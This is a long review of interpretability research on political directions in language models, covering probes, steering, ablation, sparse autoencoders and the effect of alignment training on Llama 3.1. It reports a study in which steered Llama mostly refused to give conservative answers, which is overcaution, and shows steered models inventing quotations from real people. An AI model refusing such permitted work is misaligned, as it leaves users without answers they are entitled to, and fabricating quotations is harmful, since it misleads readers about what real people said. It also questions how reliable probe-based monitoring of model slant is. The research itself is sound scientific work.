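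A better test of a shared direction is to apply American probes to other countries without retraining them. Kim and colleagues did this with Llama-2 for 411 parties from around the world. The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.531 with left-right scores based on the parties' manifestos. The correlation was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but much weaker in some other countries and negative in a few. These national figures are rough because each is based on only a few parties. Still, the direction seems to transfer best to English-speaking countries, either because their politics resembles American politics or because the training text covers it better.

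### More than one political axis

A single left-right direction can also combine opinions that don't always go together. Hu and colleagues give the example of France's National Front, which people usually call far right even though it supports some left-wing economic policies. They therefore trained separate probes for four divisions: equality versus markets, global versus national interests, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition.

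At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, some of these directions overlapped unexpectedly. The direction for one left-wing concept had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for authority, which Hu and colleagues class as right-wing. By layer 28, the correlation had fallen to −0.17. They describe this as the model first confusing left-wing and right-wing concepts and then separating them. But left-wing and right-wing statements hardly differ in the early layers, so the high correlation at layer 8 may only mean that the method, which follows the greatest variation, found a shared feature of the wording rather than a political one.

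The stronger evidence for using several axes comes from tests on new statements from two online political quizzes. A probe trained on one combined left-right axis became less accurate on these, while the four specialised probes remained accurate. A combined probe can apparently do well on familiar statements by relying on associations between issues that do not hold elsewhere.

### Directions that change with the conversation

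Researchers usually train a probe on short, isolated prompts, but people use language models in long conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give wrong answers. After a few exchanges, the probes classified false answers as true. A direction for ethical answers flipped in the same way.

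The first probe might have detected the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained another probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to work in both situations. It still failed in longer role-plays. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the probe's readings reversed for questions on that subject but hardly changed for basic science questions. In a scripted debate between two models, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed sides.

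The experiment did not include political directions, but a model playing a partisan is in a similar situation. The effect was weaker in Gemma's 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in its 4-billion-parameter version. Most political probing has used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models could be less stable than the published results suggest.

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, then recorded its activations for 9,493 common words. For each role, they built a liberal-conservative axis and a good-bad axis by averaging the differences between pairs of opposite terms.

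When the model was given no role, a word's position on the liberal-conservative axis had almost no relation to how near it was to "good" (a correlation of 0.02). Words nearer the liberal end were also nearer "good" when the model was given a liberal role (0.75), and words nearer the conservative end were when it was given a conservative one (0.79). Of the 33 axes in the study, the liberal-conservative axis changed the most in relation to the others. Seven other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, changed in similar ways. The changes also resembled the differences between word embeddings that the researchers trained separately on liberal and conservative texts (an average correlation of 0.64).

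These shifts change the outputs of fixed probes. Kozlowski and colleagues trained three kinds of probe to recognise morally acceptable actions, using uncontroversial examples and giving the model no political role. For controversial actions that they expected conservatives to approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3 and 21 percent when the model played a liberal, and between 67 and 97 percent when it played a conservative. The same probes remained accurate on ordinary moral questions in both roles.

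A political probe's zero point may be unreliable for a similar reason. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam applied the tweet probe to 84 unfinished sentences on subjects from abortion to cooking a steak. The average reading was 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet (0.080), even though the model completed the political sentences with balanced summaries. The unfinished sentences differ from tweets in many ways besides politics, and any of these differences could shift the reading.

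Kim and colleagues propose using their probes to monitor the political slant of a model's answers. Before using a probe this way, researchers would need to test it on more than short prompts. They would also need to compare its readings with human ratings of long conversations, including ones in which the model has taken a side.

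## Testing whether the direction drives what a model writes

A probe can show that political information is present in a model's activations, but the layers that produce the text might not use it, as is presumably the case in Nourji's name-reversal task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses the information by removing it and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes. It found that a probe's success need not match how much a task depends on the probed property, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports.

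### Adding to a direction and deleting it

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, without changing its prompt or its weights. Kim and colleagues altered the outputs of selected attention heads at every token:

x → x + ασθ

Here x is the list of the head's activations, θ is the list of probe weights for that head, and σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary. The researchers choose the strength α, with positive values for conservative and negative values for liberal. For example, if a head has two activations and probe weights of 0.3 and −0.2, a senator whose activations are (−1, 1) has a reading of −0.5. If σ is 0.1 and α is 10, steering adds (0.3, −0.2). This changes the head's output to (−0.7, 0.8) and raises the reading to −0.37. The later layers then use the altered output.

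Ablation deletes the part of an activation that lies along the direction:

x → x − (x·v)v

Here v is the direction rescaled to length 1. For the same senator, the result is about (0.15, 0.23), which gives a reading of 0. Any component perpendicular to the direction stays the same.

Adding to the direction tests whether it is sufficient to change an essay's slant, and deleting it tests whether the model relies on it to produce a slant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* draws a similar distinction between removing information and patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another.

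### Steering essays on nine issues

Kim and colleagues had Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna complete statements that began "Regarding [ISSUE], I believe that". They used nine issues, seven steering strengths from −30 to 30, and six different numbers of altered attention heads, from 16 to 96, which produced 1,134 essays across the three models. GPT-4o rated each essay's politics on a seven-point scale. To check these ratings, they had three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans rate 21 of the Llama-2 essays. GPT-4o's agreement with the average human rating was 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

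Essays became more conservative as α increased. With 64 or more altered heads, the correlation between α and slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. The correlations are moderate, partly because essays on some issues are more liberal than essays on others at any value of α. When α was beyond ±30, fewer than 40 percent of the essays were coherent.

The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion, and weakest for free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because people hold a wider range of positions on the first two. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that, across many behaviours, steering works better when the differences between opposite examples point in similar directions. Another possible reason, then, is that liberals and conservatives differ less consistently on free speech,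 so a single direction captures less of their disagreement.

Some steered essays took both sides of an issue. At a steering strength of 20, Llama-2 wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. Steering had added a conservative position without removing the default one.

The method also worked on two events that happened after Llama-2's training data ended, a nuclear energy law and the 2023 car workers' strike. The model wrote essays from a neutral list of facts about each event, and their slant correlated with α at 0.479 and 0.470. The model could not have memorised partisan reactions to these events, so the direction must affect something more general than stored opinions.

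In Llama-2, steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering heads in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022. The late heads in Llama-2 therefore hold political information that hardly affects the essays. The researchers didn't test other models this way.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered the newer Llama 3.1 8B on the Political Compass Test. They used the difference between the average activations for liberal and conservative texts, rather than probe weights, and altered a quarter of the model's heads. In English, the answers moved towards the intended side under all 11 wordings of the prompt. Directions built from English texts also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but often made the replies worse. When they steered Turkish answers in the liberal direction, the average number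 of refusals and irrelevant replies rose from 0.6 to 32.8 on the 62-statement test.

### Reversed stances and invented quotations

Tam steered the same model, but altered the full 4,096-number state at layer 18. By that layer the direction was stable, and enough layers remained to process the change. Tam tried 150 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences on disputed issues, and shifted the activations by 15 to 30 percent of their length.

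Steering reversed the position taken in some completions. When the model completed "Medicare for All would", it described a "more equitable and effective" system if steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" if steered right. Other completions changed mainly in tone. The model described Bernie Sanders as "a champion of the working class" when steered left and as "the radical left" when steered right. Steering also affected answers to some questions that did not mention politics. Asked for good places to move to, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered in one direction, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered in the other. Its advice on home energy hardly changed.

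The model also invented quotations from real people, and Tam could not find the quoted statements anywhere. Even at the lowest steering strength, the rightward Medicare text quoted the Republican congressman Mo Brooks on a "massive tax increase". Leftward texts attributed statements to the public health officials Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky. Steering is probably not the only cause, because the model also made up a byline for the law professor Jonathan Turley after Tam had deleted the partisan direction. But steering seems to influence whose name appears.

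Several outputs moved the wrong way. When pushed right on repealing Obamacare, the model wrote that repeal would raise costs for people with pre-existing conditions. When pushed left on enlarging the Supreme Court, it wrote that Barack Obama had called the idea a "grave threat", and when pushed right, it argued that a court of 13 justices would be constitutional. Tam gives examples but does not count how many of the 150 prompts produced the intended shift, so it is hard to tell how common these failures were.

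### What remained after ablation

If the direction is the model's only source of partisanship, deleting it should produce neutral text. The sentence about Sanders did become neutral, a plain description of a senator from Vermont. But the Medicare sentence became "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and the Obamacare sentence included a warning of a public health crisis. Tam describes the court-packing text after deletion as left-leaning, although in the published example court packing is "a disaster for American democracy", which is closer to the Republican position.

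Tam offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. One is that the model generally leans left, and that this lean is spread through its weights, so deleting a single direction cannot remove it. This explanation fits the Obamacare text but not the conservative text on Medicare.

Another possible explanation is that partisanship occupies several dimensions. Deleting one direction could then leave a lean to either side, which fits the examples better. This explanation also agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding of separate political directions. Researchers could test this by deleting several directions in turn and checking whether the remaining lean shrinks.

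The third possibility is that layers after 18 rebuild the deleted information from other parts of the activation. A probe trained on those later layers after the deletion would show whether party had become readable again. Tam does not report either test.

Another problem is that the deletion sets the reading to zero, which is not necessarily neutral. The unfinished sentences in Tam's follow-up study had readings that averaged well above zero, so setting a typical sentence's reading to zero pushes it towards the Democratic side. Setting it to the average for similar sentences would be a fairer test. The published examples also lack the model's unaltered completions, so a reader cannot tell whether the Medicare text kept a lean or acquired one from the deletion.

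### From essays to other political tasks

If a model has one general political viewpoint, steering should also affect tasks other than writing opinions. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) applied Kim and colleagues' method to three models and tested three further tasks.

In the first test, the models classified 240 short policy statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. GPT-4o mini had written the statements in the names of 40 members of Congress. Steering Llama-2 left made it label most statements conservative, and steering it right made it label most of them liberal. Zhang compares this to a reader who moves left and then sees more of the world as right-wing.

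The table gives the correlation between α and the average label for different numbers of altered heads. A negative value means that steering left produced more "conservative" labels. (The scoring rule that the paper prints would reverse the sign, but its plot and its discussion both support this reading.)

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
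| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Each correlation uses only seven points, one for each steering strength α, so values between about −0.75 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance. A value near −1 means the labels followed α closely, but they may have changed only slightly. Llama-2's results are fairly consistent, but Llama 3.1 mostly shifts the opposite way, calling more statements liberal when steered left.

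The change of viewpoint could explain the Llama-2 result, but steering could also affect the label words directly. American conservatives often use "liberal" as a criticism, so conservative steering could make that word more likely regardless of the statement's content. Replacing the labels with arbitrary letters would help separate the two explanations.

In the second task, the models had to say who a liberal or a conservative would vote for, Joe Biden or Donald Trump. For the liberal, all three models nearly always chose Biden, regardless of steering. For the conservative, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction, but Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered right.

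In a thesis with the same main title, Zhang (2026) suggests that voting depends on other information, such as knowledge about the candidates, that the role in the prompt overrides the steering, or that training on human preferences interferes with it. The liberal result may need no special explanation, because the models had to complete "The person would most likely vote for", and even a well-informed conservative would predict that a liberal votes for Biden. A question that did not state the voter's politics would test steering better.

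Llama-2's third task was to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. GPT-5 rated the results more left-leaning at −30 and more right-leaning at 30. One leftward rewrite added a reference to "systemic oppression" to a statement on transgender rights. The rightward rewrite of the same statement became incoherent partway through.

The thesis also applied the method to images. Probes trained on prompts with politicians' names gave readings that correlated with the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores at 0.54 for official portraits and 0.58 for images they had posted on Twitter. The vision model, Qwen3-VL, may have recognised some of the faces, and party alone could account for much of either correlation. Zhang then steered an image generator, Janus-Pro, using the prompt "A politician". It drew softer expressions when steered left and stiffer ones when steered right. This result rests on a few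 examples, and nobody rated the pictures blind.

### Random directions and other controls

A large enough change to a model's activations may alter its output regardless of the change's direction. Researchers therefore compare a steering direction with random directions of the same length. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered stories towards or away from social events, one random direction lowered the measured share of social events by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The chosen direction still moved the share by 34 points one way and 25 the other, relative to the random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that random changes made some larger Qwen models drift towards English.

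The published political steering results would be stronger with a control that steers along a random direction. Kim and colleagues' comparison of layers partly serves as a control, since similar changes to late attention heads had no effect. But changes to late heads have fewer remaining layers to affect, so a random direction in the early layers would be a better comparison.

Random directions are also an easy standard to beat. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, tested this by substituting the direction for a different kind of bias. This direction had less than half the effect of the correct one, but about three to four times the effect of a random one. Political studies need a similar comparison because other directions can also move political answers. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) built a direction in a Llama model from the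 difference between white voters and Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. As the strength of this direction rose from 0 to 8, the simulated Democratic vote rose from 58 to 100 percent. Race and party are correlated in the United States, so the direction may include partisan information, but its effect on votes does not show that it represents ideology.

The most accurate direction for reading a property may be a poor one for steering. In an experiment with conflicting instructions, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that the direction which best separated the cases raised the target behaviour only from 0.132 to 0.156, while another direction raised it to 0.530.

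### Political neurons

Other researchers have looked for individual neurons instead of directions. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-wing and right-wing versions of four models on six topics. They selected the neurons whose activations differed most between the two versions. About 4.35 percent of neurons differed strongly on every topic, and another 0.65 percent only on particular topics.

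The researchers then copied these neurons' activations from a right-wing version of the model into the original as it wrote. Copying the general neurons' activations moved answers to the right on all topics, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on their own topic. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had to label every answer either left or right, so a shift from left-leaning to balanced could count as a shift to the right.

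In a different experiment, they also used random neurons as a control. Training a model on right-wing answers about one topic usually shifts its answers on others. In Llama 3.1 8B, freezing the general neurons during this training reduced the average spillover from 0.63 to 0.42 on the team's error measure. When the researchers froze randomly chosen neurons instead, it was 0.69. This is good evidence that the general neurons help spread a political shift from one topic to another, but weaker evidence about the original model, because the researchers chose these neurons by how much they changed during further training.

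### Moving the output and relying on the direction

Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the direction produces the model's usual slant. Suppose an essay's slant is twice its position on the direction, minus 1, and every ordinary essay has a position of 0. The ordinary slant is then −1, and it comes entirely from elsewhere in the network. Steering the position to 1 changes the slant to +1, but deleting the direction from an ordinary essay changes nothing.

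The size of the push matters for the same reason. Gurgurov and colleagues rescaled each direction to length 1, so their strength of 25 moved each altered head by 25 times its normal spread along that direction. Ordinary prompts would almost never produce such values. Kim and colleagues did not rescale their directions, so their strengths cannot be read as multiples of the normal spread. Tam's experiment used a push of 15 to 30 percent of the activation's length. If that length were spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions, each would carry about 1.6 percent of it, far less than the push.

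To test whether a model ordinarily uses the political direction, researchers could limit their changes to values that the model produces by itself. For example, they could run a prompt about Elizabeth Warren, replace only the activations' position along the direction with the value from a prompt about Rand Paul, and see whether the statement it writes becomes more conservative. If it did, and the same swap along other directions had little effect, the model would probably be using the direction to imitate politicians. Essays in the model's own voice would need a separate test, because a model could use the direction to imitate a senator but not to form its default opinions.

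## What alignment training does to the political direction

Tam's steering experiments used only the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so they could not show whether alignment training created the partisan direction or whether it already existed. In the follow-up study, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to both the aligned model and the base model it came from. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from what the model writes. Much of the evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding structure in activations without labels.

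### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is a direction, usually called a feature, and zᵢ, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is active. The constant b is the same for every input. The list of directions, or dictionary, is usually much longer than the activation because networks seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. Tam's dictionary has 32,768 features for activations with 4,096 dimensions.

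Suppose an activation has two numbers, b is (0.1, 0.2), and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (1.3, 1.8), subtracting b leaves (1.2, 1.6). The first two features could produce this with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, but the third can produce it alone with a strength of 2. Training favours the shorter description. The usual method, as Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, set it out, makes this total as small as possible:

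‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

ĥ is the reconstructed activation, and α sets the strength of the penalty for using features. In the example, the penalty is 2.8α for the two-feature version and 2α for the one-feature version. Tam first tried a penalty of this kind, but more than 27,000 features were active at once on average, so Tam switched to a rule that keeps the 64 strongest features and sets the others to zero.

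Sparse autoencoders answer part of the objection to probes, because they are trained without party labels and a feature is useful to them only if it helps reconstruct activations. If some features still divide texts by party, politics must account for a noticeable part of the variation in the activations.

Tam trained the dictionary on the aligned model's activations for the congressional tweets, and some of its features divide the tweets by party. The 30 tweets that most strongly activated feature 9036, mostly attacks on the Biden administration, were all Republican. The top 30 for feature 19268, about voting rights and democracy, were all Democratic. If each tweet's party were a coin toss, the chance of finding even one such feature among 32,768 would be below one in 10,000. But the tweets may not be independent, since one member of Congress or coordinated campaign could supply many of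 the 30.

Tam also used party labels later, to find these features, ranking the whole dictionary by how much each feature helped to predict a tweet's party and then reading the top tweets. Only five of the ten highest-ranked features had recognisable political content. Another, feature 7612, responded to angry rhetoric from both parties. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that sparse features work much better for steering when researchers use labelled data to identify them. Tam trained the dictionary only on politicians' tweets, so politics was bound to be prominent in it, and a dictionary trained on ordinary text would be a harder test.

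The dictionary also loses some information. At layer 18, a probe using only the 64 active features reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for one using the full activations.

### Features in recommender embeddings

Researchers have begun to apply sparse autoencoders to recommenders too. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, decomposed user embeddings built from online purchases and film ratings. They found features for particular tastes, and used the purchase features to search for people who had recently moved house or become parents. The top-ranked users were 5.3 times as likely as average to have reported the event. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, studied a matrix factorisation recommender trained on fashion purchases. Changing the features linked to women's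 clothing changed the gender mix of its recommendations. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study why recommenders favour popular items.

The features these studies describe are not political, but shopping and film data contain little political information. The table of links that Faverjon and colleagues used would be a much better place to look for political features. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that named, searchable features make it easier to infer sensitive traits from an embedding.

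### Llama 3.1 before and after alignment

Meta aligned Llama 3.1 over several rounds, using example conversations, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam recorded both versions' activations at layer 18 and measured how far they lay along the partisan direction found in the earlier study. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

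| 84 prompts | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different features active | 706 | 244 |

The prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes" scored highest in the base model, which continued it in the voice of the conservative think tank, praising free enterprise and limited government. "The ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union) fights for" scored lowest, and the base model continued it in the first person plural. The aligned model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions. The base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", while the aligned model called the topic complex and summarised arguments for and against.

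The aligned model's scores span a range less than a quarter as wide as the base model's, but their mean is further from zero. Tam describes the scores as compressed towards the centre, which fits the narrower range but not the shift in the mean.

The prompt format could explain part of the compression. A chat format surrounds each prompt with fixed markers, so the last token before the model's reply is the same for every question. If Tam read the activations at that token, the scores would be more alike and the same few features would keep appearing, even if training had changed nothing about politics. The aligned model's replies suggest that it did receive the prompts in chat format. In the earlier experiments it continued the sentence "Medicare for All would", but here it began a new sentence, "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform". Reading both models' activations at the last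 word of the prompt itself would remove this problem. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) similarly searches for features only at tokens that carry content, to avoid features triggered by the template.

### Five features that never fired

Tam then checked the five features with recognisable political content, which fired occasionally in the base model. Feature 9036, the anti-Biden one, fired on the Heritage Foundation prompt. Feature 12677, whose top tweets were about social justice, fired on six prompts. Three were about abortion, the ACLU and Planned Parenthood, but the others were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car, so the social justice label is at best incomplete. In the aligned model, none of the five fired on any of the 84 prompts.

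Tam stresses that the features were at zero, not just weaker. However, the dictionary keeps only the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a feature at zero may be weak rather than absent. If alignment training strengthened a few dozen features connected with formal answers, they could push a political feature out of the top 64 even if the political feature itself had not changed.

A concept may also seem to exist in only one version of a model because the other version encodes it with a different combination of features, as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) warns. This could be happening here, since the two versions of Llama shared only 18 of their 64 active features on an average prompt.

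The aligned model can activate the five features, because Tam's dictionary learned them from that model's activations. They fire on partisan tweets. Tam found that they don't fire on short, mostly neutral prompts, which doesn't show that they are inactive in the aligned model in general.

### Where the score of 0.169 comes from

The aligned model's average score is on the Republican side although its text is balanced. To find out why, Tam split the score into parts. If ω is the partisan direction and ε is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, then

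h·ω = b·ω + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·ω) + ε·ω

On average across the 84 prompts, the constant b contributes 0.114 to the score (68 percent), the features 0.041 (24 percent) and the error 0.013 (8 percent).

Tam interprets the constant as the average position of the congressional tweets that the dictionary learned from. But the published averages are −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican tweets, and no mixture of the two can average 0.114. Perhaps Tam centred the tweets' scores on zero but not the prompts' scores, or b moved away from the average during training, which the method doesn't prevent.

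The constant is the same for both models, so the whole increase in the mean comes from the features and error. In the base model, these together contributed −0.013, which put the mean of 0.101 slightly below the constant. In the aligned model, they contributed about 0.055.

On a typical prompt, about 34 features pushed the aligned model's score towards the Republican side by 0.232 in total, and about 30 pushed it the other way by 0.191. Feature 32143 had the largest effect on 83 of the 84 prompts. Its average strength was 1.2 and its alignment with the partisan direction was 0.027, so it added about 0.03 per prompt. That is 79 percent of the net Republican push, but only about a fifth of the full score.

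The 20 tweets that activated this feature most strongly covered subjects as varied as the January 6 attack on the Capitol, Afghanistan, civil rights and fentanyl. They shared a format, with numbered points, citations and the tone of an official investigation, and 18 of them were Republican. Tam concludes that the feature tracks a formal style, which Republicans happened to use more in this collection of tweets and which alignment training encourages in every answer. An aligned model can therefore score as slightly Republican because it writes in numbered lists.

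Twenty tweets are a small sample, but there is separate evidence that preference training promotes style. Ferrao and colleagues trained a small add-on to adjust the sparse features of Google's Gemma 2, using a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the add-on raised the proportion of active features concerned with style and formatting by 256 percent and lowered the proportion concerned with concepts such as honesty and safety by 54 percent. Switching off its changes to the style features raised the training loss from 2.46 to 3.21, while switching off its changes to the honesty and safety features raised it only to 2.67. The experiment did not involve politics, and the add-on only imitates ordinary preference training, but the result makes Tam's explanation more believable.

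A political probe can therefore score text as closer to one party just because the text is formal. This error matters most when researchers use the probe to compare two versions of a model that write in different styles.

### Steering one feature at a time

To test whether the features affect the generated text, Tam added them one at a time to both models' layer 18 activations. Two were policy features (9036 and 19268) and three were style features (including 32143). Tam also steered along the full partisan direction as a control. With 12 prompts and five strengths from −6 to 6, this produced 360 texts per model.

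Adding feature 9036 at a strength of 6 led the base model to call federal diversity programmes "a joke". With the same feature added at the same strength, the aligned model wrote that the programmes "are designed to promote diversity, equity, and inclusion". Its answer was nearly the same when Tam added feature 19268 instead, except that it also mentioned historical and systemic barriers. Advice on cooking a steak hardly changed in either model.

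The contrast on diversity programmes is striking, but the other political examples are weaker. The base model wrote that abortion access should be a right, not a privilege, both with and without steering on feature 19268. Steering added a passage about the Hyde Amendment, which bans federal funding for abortion. Tam did not have the texts rated, so the size of the difference between the models is hard to judge.

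Tam also reports that steering shifted the partisan score by exactly the same amount in both models, and takes this as a sign that the aligned model's internal representation still responds. But the shift follows from arithmetic, because in any model, adding a fixed amount of a feature changes the score by that amount times the feature's alignment with the partisan direction.

At a strength of 6, the full direction moved the score by 12.00 and feature 9036 moved it by 1.46, about an eighth as much. Most of the push from feature 9036 was therefore at right angles to the partisan direction. The aligned model may not have responded to it because the push along the partisan direction was weak.

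### Whether the connection is cut

The aligned model still contains partisan information, since a probe can predict party from its activations and its dictionary contains features that distinguish the parties. The probe's score may partly reflect recognition of individual authors, though.

It is less certain that the same structure existed before alignment. Tam fitted the partisan direction to the aligned model only, and cautions against interpreting the base model's scores along it as partisan. The base model's completions seemed to match its scores, for example for the Heritage Foundation and the ACLU. But a proper comparison requires training a second probe on the base model's activations and measuring how close the two directions are.

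The claim that alignment training "severs" the causal path from the direction to the text is the hardest to accept, because steering along the full direction changes what the aligned model writes. Tam cites those results as evidence that the partisan structure survives, but they are also evidence that later layers still respond to it.

A weakened connection would explain both results. Suppose the slant of the base model's text is twice its position along the direction, and the slant of the aligned model's text is a fifth of its position. A prompt that moves the position by 0.5 changes the base model's slant by 1 and the aligned model's by 0.1, which few readers would notice. Pushing the position by 10 would still change the aligned model's slant by 2. The full-direction control could help show whether the connection is weak or severed, but the examples in *The Neutral Mask* come only from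 single features.

Single features can also be poor tools for steering. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that language models arrange some concepts, such as temperatures and days of the week, along curves. A sparse autoencoder often covers such a curve with many features that each respond to one stretch of it, so adding a single feature pushes the activation off the curve. They did not study politics, but if partisanship has a similar shape, failing to steer a model with one feature would be weak evidence that the model does not use its overall representation of partisanship.

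In other experiments, single political features do affect aligned models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares the aligned Llama model that Tam studied with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Strengthening one Llama-specific feature turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, agreement with this view rose steadily with steering strength, while the text stayed coherent. The same steering had almost no effect on Qwen.

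National pride is not the same as party politics, and the researchers searched a large dictionary for features likely to matter, while Tam tested five. The national pride feature also appeared in only four of five training runs. Still, the result shows that at least one single-feature push can move the aligned Llama towards a political position. The crosscoder was trained on web pages and chat conversations instead of tweets, so its features may be closer to the ones the model uses when it answers questions.

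An older study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced the model's choice of anti-immigration answers from 25 percent to almost none. But the effects were hard to predict from the texts that activated a feature. A feature for anti-abortion views raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while one specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9. Tam's policy features were also named based on the texts that activate them, so other features may change the aligned model's answers more.

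### Parallels and a rival explanation

The idea that alignment training bypasses information instead of removing it came from research on toxic language. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 before and after direct preference optimisation. The model became less toxic, but its weights barely changed, including those that promote toxic words. Many small changes together kept the model from using those weights. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later studied four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that quietening a few toxic neurons does not fully explain the reduction. The effect of alignment training on the political direction could be similarly complicated.

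Nobody seems to have repeated Tam's comparison on another pair of base and aligned models. Tam acknowledges that other developers' training methods could have different effects and names Grok, which has a deliberately distinctive voice, as a likely exception.

The closest study to a replication supports a different explanation. In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) applied publicly available feature dictionaries to the aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B as they processed 126 political statements. Gemma activated 18,458 different features and Llama 4,412. Llama's features mostly concerned structure and procedure, which fits Tam's finding that the aligned model relies on a small set of features tied to style. When Kabir steered the models towards conservative answers, Gemma gave more conservative answers, while Llama mostly refused to answer.

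Kabir argues that Llama refuses because it lacks the internal features to argue a conservative position, not because training taught it to hold back. Removing a small set of political features from Gemma made it refuse more often, which fits this view. On Tam's account, by contrast, the aligned model has the political knowledge but doesn't use it.

The feature counts don't show whether alignment training caused Llama's shortage of political features. Different teams trained the two dictionaries, and their settings may account for part of the gap. Llama's dictionary was also trained on the base model, so it may miss features specific to the aligned one. An easy further test would be to run the base model on the same 126 statements using that dictionary. If the base model activated many political features, the shortage would have arisen during alignment, or because the dictionary fits the aligned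 model less well. If it activated just as few, alignment training would not be the cause.

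## What the political direction does to a feed, and what removing it does

A recommender that ranks by inner product gives extra points to items on the user's own side of its political direction, as in the reconstruction of X's recommender. If *w* is that direction, rescaled to length 1, the score of an item *q* for a user *p* splits into two parts:

p·q = (p·w)(q·w) + the rest

Here p·w is the user's political position and q·w is the item's. The rest of the score depends on everything else the embedding captures, such as subject, language and popularity.

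Suppose a left-wing user is at −1 on the political direction, and three articles about pensions are at −1, 0 and 1. If the rest of the score is 2 for each article, the totals are 3, 2 and 1, so the left-wing article comes first even though the user is equally interested in the subject of all three. For a user at −0.1, the totals would be 2.1, 2 and 1.9. The order is the same, but a small difference in subject or popularity could reverse it.

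The formula multiplies positions instead of comparing them, so it can also favour items more extreme than the user. An article at −3 would score 5 for the user at −1, more than the article at the user's own position. Barberá's model of follows instead gives the highest probability to politicians close to the user. In a real recommender, the rest of the score may cancel the advantage of extreme items, because they often have small audiences.

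### Deleting a direction, and why once may not be enough

Linear erasure changes an embedding so that no linear model can read a given attribute from it. The basic step is the projection that researchers use for ablation in language models:

h → h − (h·w)w

Applying this to every user and item removes the political part of every score and leaves the rest unchanged.

However, other directions may still contain political information. In the earlier example of tweets that differed by party on two numbers, a trained probe relied almost entirely on one of them. Deleting the probe's direction leaves the other number nearly intact, so a new probe would reach an AUC of about 0.61.

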